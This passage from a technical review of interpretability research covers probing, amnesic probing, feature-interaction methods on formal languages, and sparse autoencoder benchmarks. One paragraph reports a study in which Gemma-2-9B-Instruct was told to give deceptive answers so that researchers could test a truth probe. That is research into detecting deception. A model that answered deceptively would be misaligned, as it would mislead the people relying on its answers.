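- the grammar's probability for the word (rank correlation 0.54)
- the model's probability for the word (0.59)
- the size of the difference between the two (−0.51)

The third correlation means that the probe tends to do worse on words where the model departs further from the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that representing parts of speech is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance", and Jumelet repeats the claim unchanged in the thesis.

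### Whether the model uses the information

The correlations don't establish this, because the difficulty of the word could explain all three. The probe does worse on words that are improbable under the grammar, and that improbability doesn't depend on the model. If the model's errors are also larger on improbable words, as LeBrun and colleagues found for whole sentences, the probe's failures and the model's errors will coincide even if neither causes the other. Comparing only words that are equally probable under the grammar would have been a better test.

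The formula for hidden words is a better argument for the claim, because in it the surrounding words affect a hidden word's probability only through the probabilities of its possible categories. A model that matched the grammar perfectly would have to compute something equivalent. But the grammar has hundreds of fine categories, and the probe tested for a single broad one. The model might also produce the right word probabilities without representing parts of speech separately.

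A direct test is to remove the information and see whether predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT and concluded that part of speech matters for predicting words. But their method removed hundreds of directions from BERT's representations and could easily damage other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods, which remove only one direction for each of 45 parts of speech. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57 per cent to 34 per cent with one method and 38 per cent with the other, but stayed just under 57 per cent when they removed the same number of random directions. With the older method, removing random directions reduced accuracy even more than removing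 parts of speech, so that method could not show which information mattered.

BERT does use information about parts of speech, and Jumelet and Zuidema's DeBERTa probably does too. It is less clear that this information is a "prerequisite", because BERT still predicted more than a third of the hidden words correctly after the removal. However, the methods only remove information that a linear probe could extract, so some may have remained in another form. The same experiment on DeBERTa would be more informative, because researchers could use the grammar to measure how far each prediction had moved from the correct probability.

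Even when a model uses the information a probe finds, the probe may not show where that information comes from. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they told to give deceptive true-or-false answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Only about 12 per cent of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

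## Whether methods that work on controlled data can be trusted on natural language

A probe for parts of speech examines one word at a time, but much of grammar consists of relations between words. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested methods for detecting these relations, first on small networks trained on simple formal languages, where they knew which symbols depended on each other, and then on a model that classifies English sentences. One method that worked well on the formal languages did no better than chance on English.

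### Recovering known rules

Feature attribution usually gives each word a single score, which doesn't show whether the word mattered on its own or only together with another. A feature interaction is the part of an output that depends on two or more inputs jointly. In a string of brackets, for example, an opening bracket is correct only if it has a matching closing bracket, so a faithful method should find a strong interaction between the two.

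To measure interactions, researchers remove symbols from the input and see how the output changes. The network needs something in every position, so they have to replace a removed symbol, for instance with zeros or with a symbol drawn from the training data. Jumelet and Zuidema combined several kinds of replacement with several ways of calculating the interaction:

- Group Ablation removes two symbols together and measures the change in output.
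- The Shapley Interaction Index, which comes from game theory, measures what two symbols contribute together beyond their separate contributions, averaged over all combinations of the other symbols. The Shapley-Taylor Interaction Index is a close variant.
- Archipelago keeps a group of symbols and replaces all the others.
- Integrated Hessians uses derivatives to estimate how much one symbol changes the effect of another.

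They trained small LSTMs to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones, until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test data. Then they ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and noted the position of its true partner. A score of 1 means the true partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols of a string had to be identical and the rest were random, as in "aabcb". Even here, the choice of replacement strongly affected the scores. With zeros as the replacement, the five methods scored between 0.30 and 0.83. With replacements from other well-formed strings, Archipelago scored 0.24 and the other four scored 1.00. With replacements from corrupted strings, Archipelago scored 1.00 and Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31.

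The second language consisted of nested brackets of two types. Group Ablation scored 0.684 with zeros and 1.000 when the replacement was the same bracket of the other type. This replacement works because it keeps a string well-formed only if both partners change. In "([])", changing the outer pair gives "", which is still correct, while changing the first and third brackets gives "[[))", which is not. (As the paper defines Group Ablation, true partners would then get the lowest score, so the ranking presumably ran the other way.)

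The Shapley Interaction Index makes use of the same contrast. If v is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the string stays as it is, the interaction between two brackets is

v(both kept) − v(only first kept) − v(only second kept) + v(neither kept)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for true partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair.

English has no obvious equivalent of swapping bracket types. A more general option is to sample the training data for replacements that fit the remaining symbols, and the two Shapley methods scored about 0.99 with these. Archipelago scored near or below chance with every replacement. On a third language, made of palindromes, the three best methods scored below 0.5 with zeros as replacements. They scored highest with replacements drawn from other palindromes, so the best choice of replacement varied even among toy languages.

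### From brackets to English

For the English test, Jumelet and Zuidema used a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether sentences are linguistically acceptable. Since nobody knows which rules such a model follows, they compared the interactions with syntax trees from an automatic parser. These trees link each word to the word it depends on, such as "sugar" to "mixed" in "I mixed the sugar into the butter".

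| Method | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | Brackets: sampled | English: zeros | English: padding | English: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.491 |
| Shapley | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 | – |

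"Padding" is a special token that normally fills empty positions, and "sampled" means that all the replacements were drawn together from real text, regardless of the remaining symbols. Zeros were a poor choice for brackets but among the best for English. Group Ablation with sampled replacements fell from 0.938 to chance.

Jumelet and Zuidema ask whether a method that is faithful on a toy task remains faithful on natural language, which they call the Attribution Generalisation problem. They say their results could mean either that success on formal languages doesn't predict success on English, or that it does and RoBERTa relies less on these syntactic links than they had expected. We can't tell which from the scores, because there is no known answer for English to compare them with.

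The comparison is also incomplete because the English test omits the two replacements that worked best for brackets, swapping types and fitting the remaining symbols. The sampled replacements for English came from simple counts over 100,000 sentences from Google Books, whereas those for brackets came from the network's own training data. A score of 0.7 is not necessarily impressive, because English words often stand next to the word they depend on, so a method that always ranked neighbours first would probably beat chance too. Jumelet and Zuidema say it would be premature to conclude that synthetic tasks can't predict behaviour on more complex ones.

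The large grammar was meant to narrow this gap. Its text resembles English far more than brackets do, and every sentence still comes with its true tree. Researchers could apply the same interaction methods to a model trained on this text and check the results against the trees to see which methods still work. Jumelet calls this a natural next step in the thesis, but neither the thesis nor *Transparency at the Source* includes the experiment.

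Jumelet also suggests varying the grammar's complexity to see how faithfulness changes as models become less accurate. One way would be to stop the state splitting after one, two or three cycles, which would give increasingly detailed grammars of the same treebank. There would still be a gap between the most detailed grammar and natural language, because even that grammar lost cues that the original novels contain.

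### What perfect accuracy guarantees

The scores on formal languages measure faithfulness only if the networks follow the rules. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that they must, because a network can only reach perfect accuracy "without resorting to spurious heuristics". A shortcut that fails on some strings would lower its accuracy.

However, a network could solve their bracket task by counting the opening and closing brackets of each type, without checking the order of the brackets. They corrupted each string by changing a single bracket into any other bracket, which always leaves at least one type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that only counted would wrongly accept "([)]", but no corrupted string in the task has this form.

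The results suggest that the network did more than count. A network that only counted would still accept a string if any "(" and any ")" in it both changed type, so Group Ablation could not have reliably picked out the true partner. Group Ablation's perfect score means that the network responded differently when the brackets were not partners. These responses to altered strings are evidence that the network tracked nesting, which its accuracy alone could not guarantee.

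A related difficulty is that two networks may agree on every real string and still respond differently when symbols are replaced with zeros, because neither was trained on such strings. Jumelet and Zuidema note that networks may behave erratically on these inputs. A low score with zeros may therefore accurately describe how the network treats unfamiliar input but be weak evidence of how it handles the language.

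The argument from accuracy is even weaker for the large grammar, because the models did not quite reach the perplexity bound and some of the remaining gap could come from shortcuts. The more realistic a grammar is, the harder it is for a model to learn perfectly, and so the less certain researchers can be about the model.

### Looking inside the network

In the thesis, Jumelet leaves open whether the methods transfer to natural language and concedes that the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". The study began in 2021, when attribution methods dominated the field and research into the internal mechanisms of networks was just beginning. Jumelet thinks faithfulness may be less of a problem for methods tied closely to a model's components. These methods work at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the implementational level, which concerns how a system's parts carry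 out a computation.

Experiments on bracket languages give reason for caution about this hope. In a transformer, attention determines how much each position draws on each earlier one, and an intuitive solution for brackets is to attend to the last unclosed opening bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers that predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not show this pattern. Across 40 random starting points, attention patterns differed by 2.20 on average, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

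Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can generate the bracket language while attending equally to all earlier positions. This is possible because matching pairs cancel out, since a completed pair has no effect on which bracket must close next. In practice, transformers restricted to equal attention reached more than 99 per cent accuracy. Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that inspect components one at a time.

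The transformers trained in the ordinary way did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned the correct algorithm, despite their near-perfect accuracy on shorter strings.

A method that considers the whole network and intervenes on it can still give ambiguous results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". A network can compute this function by checking that at least one is true and that not both are, or by checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation.

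Several different subnetworks reproduced the output perfectly. More than one algorithm also passed a stricter test, in which the researchers changed internal values and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Méloux and colleagues point out that this is a problem only for someone who wants the one true explanation. Any explanation that lets people predict or control a network may be enough if that is their goal.

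These results are less of a problem for interaction methods, which make claims only about inputs and outputs. Two networks that respond identically to every altered string get the same interaction scores, even if they work differently inside. Knowing the data is not enough to verify claims about internal mechanisms.

One safeguard is to run the same method on an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy from a BERT model with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to reveal social emotions in a dead salmon. If a method recovers a grammar's rules about as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, its success is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

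### Sparse autoencoders and known ground truth

Much recent interpretability research uses sparse autoencoders. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, used them to find features in Gemma. Three studies have tested sparse autoencoders against a known ground truth, and none cites Jumelet and Zuidema.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English, and more than 99 per cent of the text these models generated was valid. They knew the grammars behind the data but not the models' mechanisms. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that closely matched the grammars, including one for each English part of speech and one that was active only when an arithmetic sequence needed exactly one more expression.

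Changing these features had almost no effect. The researchers fixed the adjective feature at values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model generated sentences, but the mix of parts of speech stayed about the same. When they fixed the arithmetic feature, a model that needed four more expressions still produced four. The same information may have been available elsewhere in the network. Either way, a feature's match with the grammar did not show that the model depended on that feature.

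The results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the autoencoders. When they replaced the English model's internal activity with one kind of autoencoder's reconstruction of it, 92 per cent of the generated sentences were still valid, but this fell to 0.4 per cent when they rescaled the data differently.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded features with predictable effects. The new features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did influence the next word as expected, although large changes to these features made the sentences ungrammatical. The method found no such features for brackets or arithmetic.

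They expect the main findings to hold for natural language, citing Chaudhary and Geiger's study of GPT-2, but did not test this themselves. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this expectation, since removing features did change some of Gemma's answers.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided the step from data to mechanism by not using a language model. They generated artificial internal activity directly from 16,384 known features, with about 34 active at a time. The features varied in frequency, some tended to occur together, and many formed hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". An autoencoder then had to recover the features from their sum.

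None did so perfectly. As detectors of the true features, the best autoencoders reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes trained with the correct labels. The experiment also reproduced several patterns known from real language models:

- Autoencoders did worse than supervised probes.
- The design with the best features (Matryoshka) was poor at reconstructing the activity.
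- A design that was excellent at reconstruction (Matching Pursuit) had poor features.

This is better evidence of transfer than Jumelet and Zuidema had, because the same comparisons exist for real models. But the patterns were already known, so reproducing them is less convincing than predicting new ones. Because the features were known, the researchers could also look for a cause. When they made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activity better but recovered the features less well, apparently because it was exploiting the overlap.

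Artificial activity can't show whether a network uses a feature, since there is no network. It also represents every feature as a single direction, which real activity may not do. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each autoencoder design has its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged and misses concepts that don't fit them. They tested this first on toy data and then on activity from real models, a gradual approach similar to the one Jumelet proposes for grammars. Their work suggests that even an otherwise realistic controlled test can be misleading if it lacks a property the method can't handle.

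### Checking the benchmarks

Researchers usually compare autoencoders for real language models on indirect benchmarks because they don't know the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of these benchmarks in three ways. The first was to score the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds to measure how much the score varied by chance. The second was to score 35 autoencoders trained on the artificial activity, plus a few controls, to see whether the scores followed the autoencoders' true quality. The third was to score autoencoders at successive stages of training on a real model, Gemma-2-2b, where a good benchmark should show improvement and distinguish between different autoencoders.

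Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a biased probe, trained for example on data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features most associated with gender. When they removed 500 features, the score correlated at −0.64 with how well an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. The score also fell during training on Gemma, so the benchmark was misleading at this setting on both the artificial data and the real model. Even at the standard setting of 10 features, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

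For Targeted Probe Perturbation, the results on artificial data and on Gemma agreed less well. This benchmark measures whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, damages the probe for that category more than the probes for others. On artificial data, with 10 features removed, the score had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well the autoencoder's features matched the true ones. With 500 removed, the correlation was 0.60, but on Gemma the score at that setting fell during training. Someone who judged the benchmark only by that correlation might have kept it, even though it failed on a real model. The score was also noisy. With 50 features removed, five runs on the same Gemma autoencoder had a standard deviation of 23 per cent of their average, compared with 0.2 per cent for the steadiest benchmarks.

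Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a concept, did best. For concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to represent, its scores mostly had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 with how well the autoencoders matched the true features. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable benchmark on Gemma, though it still did not reliably separate similar autoencoders.

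The results also depended on the artificial data. When Chanin varied the properties of the generated features, the correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A result from one controlled setting may therefore not hold even in another, as Jumelet and Zuidema's replacements had already shown for brackets and palindromes.

Two of the benchmarks could not be checked against known features. One has a language model describe features in words, and the other changes facts a model states about particular entities, so both need real language. A model trained on text from a large grammar might help with the first, because every word has a known category.
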